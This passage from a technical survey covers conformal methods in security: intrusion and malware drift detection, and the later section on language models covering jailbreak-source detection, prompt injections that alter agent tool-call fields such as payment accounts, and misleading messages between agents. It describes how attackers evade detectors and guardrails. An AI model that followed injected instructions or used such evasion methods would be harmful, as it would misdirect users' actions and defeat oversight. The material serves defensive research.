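Random changes are a mild test, so Li also let an attacker choose among 20 random alterations of each connection. An attacker who used a different model to choose changed up to 72% of the correct predictions on CIC-IDS-2018, but coverage stayed close to 95% when the threshold was set using altered traffic. When the attacker could see the target model's scores, coverage fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B. The proof does not cover this attacker because the choice of alteration depends on the connection.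 Even this attacker was far from the strongest possible, because he could try only 20 alterations per connection, did not use gradients and did not know the threshold.

Li defends against this attacker by scoring only features that the attacker cannot affect. If no permitted change affects those features, the prediction set for an altered connection is identical to the set for the original. Coverage therefore stays the same, even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the true label.

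Removing only the entries that the attacker controls isn't enough, because other entries may depend on them. Li finds the dependent entries by altering the controlled ones at random and recording which others change. This method can miss a dependence that does not show up in the trials.

Li tested the approach on RT-IoT2022 with three language models and three random samples for each. With all features, the models classified over 99% of clean connections correctly, but the attacker who could see their scores reduced coverage to less than 1%. With the restricted features, the model's input stayed unchanged in all 180 rounds of attack, but accuracy on clean traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, to between 86% and 92%.

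Removing only the directly controlled entries worked almost as well in the one model Li tried. The attack reduced coverage by at most one percentage point, and the model still classified 93.2% of attacked connections correctly, more than any of the fully restricted models. However, this version has no guarantee, and a stronger attacker might exploit the remaining entries.

The exact guarantee depends on the list of features that the attacker is assumed to be unable to change. Li's list for RT-IoT2022 includes connection duration and the number of packets returned by the other side. On a real network, an attacker can prolong a connection by waiting, and what a server sends back depends on what it receives. The 180 rounds could not reveal this weakness because the simulated attacker could not change those features.

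## Malware detectors replayed on years of recorded samples

Malware authors change their programs over years, which a short laboratory attack cannot imitate. Archives of dated samples record those changes, so researchers can replay them by training a classifier on the oldest samples and testing it month by month on later ones.

### Testing in order of time

*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) lists three rules for testing a detector on recorded samples, taken from an earlier framework called TESSERACT. Every training sample must be older than every test sample, all samples in a test must come from the same period, and the share of malware must be realistic, about 10% for Android apps. If the malware in a test came from 2012 and the clean apps from 2015, a classifier could succeed just by recognising old versions of Android. Researchers can also leak future information into a test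 by choosing settings, such as a threshold, after looking at data from later months.

A random split breaks the first rule. It puts some members of a malware family in the training data and others in the test data, so few families in the test data are new to the classifier. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Over seven years, a classifier that they never updated missed 38% of the malware on average.

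The F1 score combines detection power with the share of alarms that are right:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of malicious apps caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of malicious apps missed. A perfect detector scores 1. Replays often report the "area under time", which is the average F1 over the test months, with the first and last month counting half.

F1 depends on how common malware is. A detector that catches 90% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1% has an F1 of 0.90 if a tenth of the apps are malicious, but only 0.02 if one in 10,000 is. Scores from these replays are therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a network where attacks are rare.

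### Conformal evaluation

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad et al., 2017) used conformal p-values to detect that a malware classifier was becoming outdated before its performance collapsed. Its method, conformal evaluation, takes predictions from an existing classifier and assesses only whether they are reliable.

1. The classifier predicts a label for a new app.
2. The method scores how unusual the app is for that label and ranks the score among those of calibration apps that really have the label. The resulting p-value is the prediction's credibility.
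3. If the credibility is below a threshold for that label, the method rejects the prediction and sends the app to an analyst.

Suppose the classifier calls an app clean, and 12 of 400 clean calibration apps look at least as unusual as that app. Its credibility is 12/400 = 0.03, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the app goes to an analyst. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula, which omits the 1 that must be added to both counts for a conformal p-value's error guarantee to hold. No such guarantee is claimed for conformal evaluation.

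The method can also use the prediction's confidence, which is one minus the highest p-value of any other label. If "malware" has a p-value of 0.01 for the same app, the confidence is 0.99. High confidence with low credibility means the app fits no known class well, as might happen with a new malware family. Low confidence means another label fits too.

Conformal evaluation reverses the logic of conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage of at least 1−α if the data are exchangeable. If all labels have p-values of 0.03 or less, the prediction set is empty at any α of 0.03 or more and cannot contain the true label. Barbero and colleagues take such low credibility as evidence that exchangeability has failed and that the app has drifted from the training data.

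They also interpret the credibility of 0.03 as a high probability of drift, which goes too far. About 3% of clean apps that have not drifted would also have a credibility of 0.03 or less, so the share of rejected apps that have drifted depends on how common drift is.

Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying random combinations on the calibration apps. Among the combinations that rejected less than 15% of the apps, they kept the one with the highest F1 on accepted predictions. With thresholds chosen this way, no theorem bounds the errors among accepted predictions, or the number of rejections once the apps change.

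### Cheaper evaluators

The original version of Transcend retrains the classifier once for every training example, leaving that example out each time. Barbero and colleagues needed about ten minutes to train their classifier once, so they estimated that all the retraining would take 1.9 years on one processor. Their improved system, Transcendent, offers three evaluators that need less computation.

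The inductive evaluator works like split conformal prediction. It is the fastest, but its results depend on which apps are in the calibration set. The cross-conformal evaluator uses ten folds, with ten classifiers that each have their own thresholds. It accepts a prediction if more than half of the classifiers accept it. The approximate evaluator keeps only a final classifier trained on all the data, like the variant of cross-conformal anomaly detection that needs less computation. Both assume that leaving out a fold barely changes the model.

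In a small test on Windows programs, where the original method was practical to run, the predictions it accepted had an average F1 of 0.97. The same average was 0.97 for the approximate evaluator, 0.94 for the inductive one and 1.00 for the cross-conformal one.

### Five years of Android apps

Jordaney and colleagues simulated drift by merging two collections of Android apps. Barbero and colleagues criticised this because it made the later malware too easy to tell from the earlier malware. They measured the difference between earlier and later malware with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 697 in the merged data and averaged 190 in Barbero and colleagues' own data.

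The data contained 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps from 2014 to 2018, all from a single archive. Training and calibration used the 2014 apps, and testing covered the next 48 months without retraining. The classifier, Drebin, is a linear support vector machine that uses yes-or-no features such as the permissions an app requests. An app counts as unusual if it is close to the boundary between benign and malicious.

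The table gives the average F1 over the 48 months. The last three columns cover accepted predictions only, with thresholds on credibility, on both credibility and confidence, or on the classifier's output probabilities.

| Evaluator | Processor time | No rejection | Credibility | Credibility and confidence | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 46 hours | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
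| Inductive | 11.5 hours | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Cross-conformal | about 36 hours | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in less than a year. With the approximate or inductive evaluator, the F1 of accepted predictions stayed above 0.8 for two years. Adding confidence made a large difference only for the inductive evaluator.

The poor results with probabilities are surprising. For a support vector machine, the probability of the predicted label normally rises with distance from the boundary, and so does credibility. With the inductive evaluator, both should therefore rank apps with the same predicted label in the same order, so some pair of probability thresholds should reject the same apps as the credibility thresholds. Credibility's advantage may be that good thresholds are easier to find, because p-values are spread out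 between 0 and 1 while probabilities can bunch together.

### What the rejected apps were

With the approximate and inductive evaluators, the rejected predictions had an F1 of zero every month. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the classifier would have misclassified every rejected app, but this doesn't follow from the F1 score, which is calculated without counting clean apps correctly classified as clean.

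For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and the classifier catches 50 of them and raises ten false alarms. Its F1 is 100/160, or about 0.63. If it rejects 100 of its "clean" predictions, 30 of which are wrong, the F1 of the remaining predictions rises to 100/130, or about 0.77. The rejected predictions have an F1 of zero because they include no detected malware, even though 70 of them are correct.

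Something similar may have happened here. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, but the data contain only about 14 malicious apps for each day of the five years. If malware arrived evenly, at least 12 of the 26 rejected apps were clean. Unless the classifier had mislabeled all of those clean apps as malware, analysts received some apps that it had classified correctly.

If rejections had stayed at the 15% limit set on the calibration data, there would have been about 20 a day, so changes in the apps increased the workload by about a third. Barbero and colleagues compare the result with an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, but their data contain only about 142 apps a day. McFadden and colleagues cite an upper limit of 10,000 apps submitted to Google's app store each day. At the rejection rate Barbero and colleagues observed, nearly 1,900 of those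 would go to analysts each day.

A user can instead minimise rejections while requiring an F1 of at least 0.8 on the calibration data. In a test of the inductive evaluator, this kept the rejection rate below 10%, but the F1 of accepted predictions fell as the apps changed.

The evaluators rejected a fairly stable share of clean apps but a growing share of malware as the classifier got worse. Barbero and colleagues infer that changes in malware cause most of the decline. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), a later study by Chow and colleagues also found that clean apps contribute little to it. If so, an alarm calibrated on clean apps might keep roughly its intended false-alarm rate for some time while catching less and less malware.

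### Windows programs, PDF files and ordinary conformal rejection

Barbero and colleagues also tested the inductive evaluator on 117,090 Windows programs from 2017, using a classifier that combines many decision trees. In one month, a surge of unfamiliar malware caused errors when they used probability thresholds. Transcendent rejected more programs that month and made no additional errors. Malware made up 59% of the programs, far above a realistic share, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

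The third data set contained 181,792 clean and 7,163 malicious PDF files from five weeks in 2012. The files changed little over that period, and probability thresholds worked much better on them than on the Android apps. Transcendent still outperformed the thresholds, raising the F1 of accepted predictions to 1.0.

"Transcending Transcend" compared Transcendent with CP-Reject, which Linusson and colleagues published in 2018. CP-Reject uses conformal prediction in the ordinary way. It chooses the label with the highest p-value and accepts as many predictions as it can while keeping the expected number of errors below a limit. On the Android apps, accepted and rejected predictions had about the same F1, so CP-Reject did not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. It also did poorly on the Windows programs but much better on the PDF files. This pattern fits the explanation that drift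 breaks the exchangeability on which CP-Reject relies. But on the Android apps, CP-Reject used a different classifier and nonconformity score from Transcendent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejection rule.

### CADE and retraining

CADE, a drift detector from 2021, uses distances instead of p-values. It trains a neural network to compress each app into a short list of numbers, so that apps of the same class end up close together. It then flags an app if, for every known class, the app is unusually far from the centre compared with that class's training examples.

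CADE's developers compared it with conformal evaluation, but according to Barbero and colleagues, the comparison used an arbitrary nonconformity score and left out Transcend's thresholds. Chen, Ding and Wagner found that CADE has trouble with new malware families when most apps are clean, as they are in practice. In one example, a similar network placed half of a new family's apps in or near the region of clean apps.

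Analysts' labels can also be used to retrain the classifier. Chen, Ding and Wagner did this every month with 200 newly labelled apps. Their method of choosing which apps to label cut the share of malware left undetected to 9%, from 14% with the best earlier method. For comparison, they also adapted Transcendent's credibility and confidence to choose apps.

In *DRMD*, McFadden and colleagues trained a single network to choose between "clean", "malware" and "reject", rewarding correct decisions and penalizing wrong ones. Their tests included the 2014–2018 apps from the Transcendent study. Across all their tests with rejection, the average F1 over time was about 0.14 higher than with standard classifiers, but the gain varied widely.

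Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, compared these approaches on newer data, 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained on the 2021 apps, labelled 400 apps a month for retraining, and reported results for the last 30 months. Each month they used earlier scores, without labels, to set one rejection threshold for both classes, aiming for 400 rejections, so the comparison tested Transcendent's credibility but not its threshold search. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

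| Classifier | Score used for rejection | F1, all predictions | F1, accepted predictions | Errors among the 400 least certain apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Distance from the boundary | 0.304 | 0.231 | 29.7% |
| Drebin | Cross-conformal credibility | 0.322 | 0.382 | 27.2% |
| DeepDrebin | Output probability | 0.385 | 0.311 | 30.3% |
| DeepDrebin | Cross-conformal credibility | 0.384 | 0.454 | 26.7% |
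| CADE | Distance from class centres | 0.383 | 0.425 | 18.0% |
| DRMD | Output probability | 0.435 | 0.436 | 30.6% |

The last column gives the share of each month's errors that were among the 400 apps with the least certain predictions that month. A random choice of 400 apps would have contained 11.7% of the errors on average.

Rejecting predictions by credibility raised the F1 of those that remained, while rejecting them by the classifiers' own scores lowered it, even though credibility removed slightly fewer of the errors. Herzog and colleagues explain that the result depends on how the rejected apps had been labeled. Rejecting a correctly detected malicious app lowers F1, but rejecting an app that the classifier had called clean cannot remove a detection. Credibility ranks each class separately, which probably changes the mix of labels among the rejected apps. Part of its advantage therefore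 seems to come from how F1 counts errors.

CADE's distance score had a more serious problem. Among the 1% of apps it ranked as most typical, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, compared with about 8% for apps chosen at random.

Credibility also became less useful over time for spotting errors. Ranked by credibility, a wrong prediction by DeepDrebin had a 71% chance of being less certain than a correct one in the first six months, but only a 61% chance in the last six. The chance fell from 72% to 65% when the network's own probabilities were used instead. Every method's F1 score also fell from month to month despite retraining, by an average of 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points.

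Herzog and colleagues also tested five methods on the 2014–2018 apps. With only 50 new labels a month, the best method averaged an F1 of 0.83 without rejecting any predictions. Barbero and colleagues' classifier, which they never retrained, averaged 0.48, and Transcendent rejected about 800 apps a month to improve on that. The classifiers and training procedures differ, but the gap suggests that analysts' labels help more when used to retrain a classifier than when used only to handle rejected apps. The newer apps were much harder to classify, and no method averaged more than 0.44 on them, even with 400 labels a month.

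### Attacks on drift detectors

Replaying recorded malware doesn't test how attackers would adapt to a drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied attackers who must evade both a classifier and a drift detector. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware clean and it is not among the 500 most drifted apps, which analysts inspect. Those 500 were about 12% of the month's total in the Android data and about 8% in the Windows data.

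The attacker knows a tenth of the training data and uses it to build substitute models. He then computes a single change that he can apply to any malicious program. The change is meant either to make a substitute classifier classify the program as clean or to move the program towards the centre of the clean class in a substitute for CADE's network. He may only increase feature values, because removing something could break the program. For Windows programs, he can change only 17 of the 2,381 features.

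The real classifier misclassified most samples altered using a substitute classifier. On the Windows data, the attack's success rate rose from 78% with the smallest limit on the size of the change to 100% with the largest. On the Android data, it rose from 72% with 50 added features to 99% with 500.

With CADE, enlarging an already large change could lower the overall success rate. The altered programs had feature values unlike anything in the training data, so the network placed them far from the centre of the clean class and CADE flagged them for inspection.

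Transcendent has no such protection when its score is the distance from the classifier's boundary. A program pushed far onto the clean side scores as a very typical clean program, even if no real clean program resembles it. Large changes computed with a substitute classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. They could also work better against Transcendent than changes aimed at the centre of the clean class. On the Windows data, attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the malware classifier's internal features than when it used those of CADE's network.

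A score based on distance from known clean programs might close this gap, but CADE's weakness on unaltered apps shows that distance alone is not enough. A stronger attacker might evade both detectors more often, since the one tested never saw the real models and did not combine the two objectives. But evasion might also be harder in practice, because the researchers changed features rather than working programs, and on the Android data they assumed that an attacker can add any feature.

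### Evidence from deployment

All of these results come from recorded data, and none of the studies reports a live deployment of conformal evaluation. Barbero and colleagues released their software and suggest treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the classifier needs retraining. They also suggest milder responses to uncertain predictions, such as asking the owner of a possibly fake account to solve a puzzle before logging in. Herzog and colleagues note that commercial scanners already quarantine files above a preset risk threshold until an analyst can check them. Conformal evaluation needs this workflow, but the scanners' use of it is not evidence that conformal p-values would improve it.

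Live use would also be harder than the replays in some ways. Herzog and colleagues assume that analysts' labels are correct and arrive immediately, and they note that labels from antivirus programs can change over time. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky alone counted 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices, or more than 2,200 a day.

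## Tests on language models

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give a response that its rules forbid. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email. A defender can collect examples of both for calibration, but attackers keep inventing new methods that those examples don't cover. Assuming a limit on how much an attacker changes the input doesn't help either, because an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt and still ask for the same thing.

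### Recognising a new attack method

One response is to test whether the attacks have changed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) defines a "source" as an attack method used against a particular model. Its detector, Persist-3, tests whether a stream of attack prompts comes from one of the sources it was calibrated on.

1. It takes the numbers that the model computes internally for a prompt before answering, and compresses them to at most 32.
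2. For each known source, it measures how far these numbers lie from the source's average, allowing for how much that source's prompts vary. It ranks this distance among those of calibration prompts from the source, which gives one conformal p-value per source.
3. It turns each p-value into evidence against the source, −log p, and averages this evidence over the last ten prompts.
4. It takes the minimum of these averages over all known sources.
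5. It raises an alarm when the minimum has reached a threshold τ three times in a row.

Suppose there are two known sources, A and B, and every prompt comes from A. The evidence against A averages about 1, as it does for any p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the evidence against B averages 5. The null hypothesis, that the prompts come from one of the known sources, is true. But a test that raised an alarm whenever it could rule out a single source would raise a false alarm, because it can rule out B. The minimum across the sources is the evidence against the best-fitting source, so it is high only when no known source fits.

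Persist-3 averages over the ten prompts in a window for each source, then takes the minimum across sources, so a single source has to match all ten prompts. If the attacker switches from A to B, a window with five prompts from each has an average of 3 for both sources, which can cause a false alarm. After 12 prompts from B, the last three windows contain only prompts from B.

If the last 12 prompts all come from one known source, the probability of an alarm at that moment is at most

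exp(−21.9 (τ − μ)² / b²),

where μ is the average evidence against that source on its own prompts, and b is log(n+1) for n calibration prompts. The proof assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the source, that τ is above μ, and that the calibration data and all settings were fixed before the stream began and are independent of it.

This bound is weak in practice. In one experiment, τ was about 2.39, which with μ = 1 and 99 calibration prompts gives a bound of 14% at a single moment, whereas conformal test martingales can bound the chance of a false alarm over a stream of any length. A larger calibration set weakens the bound further because b grows. Qian and colleagues also choose τ from validation streams, so the bound does not guarantee a false-alarm rate set in advance.

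The researchers tested the detector with eleven attack methods on four open models from 2023 and 2024, each with seven to nine billion parameters. Newer generations have since replaced these models. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to a held-out attack method halfway. Persist-3 detected the held-out method in 45.8% of the streams. A cumulative detector, which adds up evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. When the researchers limited the cumulative detector's memory to ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%, so its advantage came from the long memory. Attack methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

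Qian and colleagues then added each detector to two existing guardrails, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, which judge prompts one at a time. After an alarm, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks that each system stopped or escalated in a replay of recorded prompts to Llama 2.

| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With the cumulative detector |
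|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points look less impressive when compared with random escalation. With Prompt Guard 2, Persist-3 escalated a further 12.1% of the prompts and caught another 7.0% of the successful attacks. The guardrail alone missed 69.6% of these attacks, so escalating a random 12.1% of all prompts would have caught about 8.4% more. Persist-3 does better than random escalation on streams that contain only known attack methods, where it escalated just 1.7% more prompts.

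These streams contained only attack prompts. Ordinary questions would probably fit none of the known sources either, so a company would first have to separate suspected attacks from the rest of its traffic.

### Conformal risk control and tool calls

Conformal prediction bounds how often a prediction set misses the true label. Conformal risk control bounds the expected value of a loss instead, such as the share of fields in a command that an attacker has changed. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never fall as the threshold rises. With n calibration examples, the user takes the highest threshold at which

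(sum of the calibration losses + 1) / (n+1) ≤ α.

The 1 stands for the new example, whose loss is unknown but can't exceed 1. So the threshold is no higher than the one that would keep the average of all n+1 losses at α. Under exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss is at most α. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, and the direction of the threshold is reversed.

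*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) applies this to agents, which are language models that act through structured commands called tool calls. A payment call, for example, has fields for the account and the amount. An injection hidden in an emailed invoice might replace the account number.

The average violation rate can be acceptable even when the risk is high in the fields that matter most. In the data, about 12% of fields were "targets", such as recipients and payment accounts. If every violation falls on a target, an average rate of 1% over all fields allows about 8% of targets to be wrong. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections, a system with a 10% limit on the average rate had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

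Rahman and colleagues therefore give each role its own threshold and limit, much as separate thresholds protect a class with low coverage. Their score compares a field's value with the untrusted text and the user's request, and is higher when the value looks more like the untrusted text. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration fields for each role. Credentials such as passwords appeared at most 22 times per calibration set, so they had to share a threshold with targets and commands. The guarantee then covers only the average over that group, and the error rate for any one role in it can exceed the limit.

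The tests compared several defences on recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025. The fixed threshold in the table imitates an earlier system called PACT.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Risk control on the average | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold for each field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
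| Risk control by role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

Risk control by role stopped every attack but also stopped most of the useful work. Restoring flagged fields to trusted values, instead of rejecting the whole call, raised the share of tasks completed to 25.2%. These results are estimates, because nobody reran the agents to see their reactions.

Most of the robustness came from using a separate threshold for each role. When the attacks or models changed and the thresholds stayed the same, these thresholds met a 2% limit as reliably without the conformal correction as with it. After recalibration on the new data, the correction raised the share of conditions that met the limit from 89.4% to 97.5%.

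The score also depends heavily on word-for-word copies of attackers' text. In a test without such copies, recalibrated thresholds still met the limit, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields.

If attacks are rare, a system can let every one through and still meet the limit, because the violation rate counts harmless fields in its denominator. For example, if attackers tamper with only one target field in 1,000, such a system has a violation rate of 0.1%, well within a limit of 1%. Attacks were far more common in the benchmarks, where attackers had targeted roughly 85% to 94% of the fields. Rahman and colleagues describe a version calibrated only on attacked fields, whose guarantee does not depend on how common attacks are. It still requires future attacks on a role to be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

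### How many samples before an unsafe one

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one on a later try. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues predict how many tries this takes in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025, later published at AISTATS 2026). Their method gives each prompt a number L. For at least about 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe answer comes at try L or later. For instance, if each answer to a prompt has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the largest L that holds with 90% probability is 106.

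Unsafe answers can be too rare to observe within a realistic number of tries. Davidov and colleagues first train a model to predict, for each prompt, low quantiles of the number of tries before an unsafe answer appears. They then generate answers to the calibration prompts, up to a predicted number of tries, and use an automatic classifier to judge them. They estimate how often each quantile level gives a bound that is too high, and choose the highest level whose estimated error rate is at most 10%.

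Checking only a random selection of calibration prompts saves computation. Each selected prompt is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a prompt with a one-in-four chance counts four times. This keeps the estimate unbiased. The chances are set to keep the average weight as low as the computing budget allows. A prompt that needs 100 times as many tries as another therefore gets a tenth of the other's chance of selection, as long as neither chance reaches 100%. The chances must not depend on the answers.

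With probability at least 1−δ over the data, coverage is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) log(1/δ) / n),

where γ is the largest possible weight and n the number of calibration prompts. With 20,000 prompts, γ = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this guarantees about 82% coverage.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences whose first halves serve as prompts. They generated about 30 million completions with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget they tested. A simpler way of allocating the tries gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. The tests treated the classifier's labels as correct, so the results don't account for its mistakes.

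The guarantee allows successive answers to one prompt to depend on each other in any way, so it could cover an attacker who keeps revising his request. But it requires the prompts to be independent draws from one distribution, and an attacker chooses his own. The 90% coverage is also an average over prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for the prompts with the highest bounds if a company picks those out and skips further checks on them.

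### Misleading answers from other models

In a multi-agent system, language models read each other's answers. In their September preprint *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested how wrong answers from other models affect coverage. They gave multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions to four open models from 2024 with seven to nine billion parameters. They calibrated prediction sets on each model's answers when it worked alone, then asked the questions again after an invented conversation in which six messages from other models all supported the same wrong answer.

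Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. It rose slightly above 90% when the messages disagreed with each other or all supported the correct answer.

An attacker can do more damage by choosing which questions to attack. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and looked at questions where confidence was low but still just above the threshold. Misleading messages lowered coverage on these from 87% to 47%. An attacker doesn't need to know the correct answers to find vulnerable questions. Attacking only the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident lowered coverage on those from 92% to 52%, but lowered overall coverage only from 90% to 86%, which routine monitoring could easily miss.

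The failure also affects systems that act on their own when the prediction set contains only one answer and otherwise ask a person. When the messages changed the combined top answer from right to wrong, such a system acted on a wrong answer 12% of the time. For the largest single model tested, with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 71%, so using a larger model was not safer here.

Reweighting for covariate shift can't repair this, because the questions haven't changed, so their weights all equal 1. The misleading messages changed the scores that the models gave to the same answers. As with attacked images, calibrating on questions paired with misleading messages would restore the guarantee only for the kind of messages used in calibration.

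### Detecting machine-generated text

Detectors of machine-generated text can be calibrated on human texts alone, because a false alarm is a human text flagged as machine-generated. If future human texts are exchangeable with the calibration set, the bound on the false alarm rate holds even when spammers or writers of fake reviews switch to a new language model. The bound does not cover machine-generated texts that the detector misses.

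In *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, a preprint from May 2025, Zhu, Ren and colleagues built a detector this way. It works with any existing detection score. One score they used, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. Another, Fast-DetectGPT, checks whether a text is more probable than the alternatives a model would typically have written.

Zhu and colleagues found that detection scores tend to rise with text length. A single threshold for all texts has to be high enough to avoid flagging long human texts, so it misses many short machine-generated ones. They therefore sort human texts into length intervals and calculate a conformal threshold for each. Limiting false alarms to 0.5% requires at least 199 human texts in each interval.

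They tested the method on four large data sets. For each, they used 5,000 human texts for calibration and 2,500 human and 2,500 machine-generated texts for testing. They report that the false alarm rate stayed within every limit from 20% down to 0.5%. The table compares detection power with a single conformal threshold and with separate thresholds for texts of different lengths. Zhu and colleagues compiled RealDet, one of the two data sets in the table, from 15 kinds of text and 22 language models.

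| Score and data set | 1% limit, single | 1% limit, by length | 0.5% limit, single | 0.5% limit, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, MAGE | 50.2% | 75.8% | 24.1% | 73.3% |
| Binoculars, RealDet | 80.8% | 86.3% | 73.6% | 84.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, RealDet | 64.5% | 73.2% | 51.7% | 69.3% |

These power figures are mostly for language models from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may be harder to detect. Paraphrasing or editing the machine-generated texts lowered power, though by less with separate thresholds. Newer models and altered machine-generated texts don't affect the bound on false alarms, but a change in the human texts does. Zhu and colleagues found more false alarms when they calibrated on one kind of text (news, scientific abstracts or answers to questions) and tested on other data.

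A later preprint studied passages of 10 to 200 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why length matters. Many detectors average a score over the tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. If human text has the same mean score at every length, a threshold set at length n₀ for a false-alarm rate α gives a rate at length n of

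1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀)),

where Φ(z) = 1 − α. A 5% threshold set at 200 tokens should then flag about 36% of human passages with ten tokens. For Binoculars, the measured rate was 29%. For a score based only on how probable the text is, it was about 1%, because the mean for human text falls in shorter passages.

Setting a separate threshold for each passage length brought the average false-alarm rate to 5% at every length, but short passages still gave little evidence of whether a machine had written them. Binoculars caught 59% of machine-generated passages with 200 tokens and 10.5% of those with ten. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should give no verdict at lengths where its power, the share of machine-generated passages it catches, is too low. When they required 80% power, the detector gave no verdict at any length they tested.

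The guarantee also holds for the mix of human texts in the calibration set as a whole, not for each kind of writing. At 50 tokens, the probability score with a 5% threshold flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. Janga and Zhan note that earlier studies found more false alarms for people writing in a second language, so such groups need their own calibration.

Checking a document several times requires a further correction. Suppose an editor runs three detectors on four excerpts of increasing length, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each of the 12 checks. The chance that at least one check falsely flags a human author can reach 12%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) proves that two procedures keep this total at 1%, but the preprint reports no experiments.

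One procedure divides the 1% among the 12 checks, which requires at least 1,199 human documents for calibration. The other runs the full sequence of checks on each calibration document and records the document's highest score. It flags a new document only if the document's highest score so far is extreme compared with the recorded scores. Stopping early is safe because the highest score so far can't exceed the highest score over the full sequence. This procedure requires only 99 human documents, but the editor must fix the rule for choosing the next check before calibration. Mandap and colleagues stress that an alarm alone does not prove a machine wrote the text, because people outside the calibration population may write differently.
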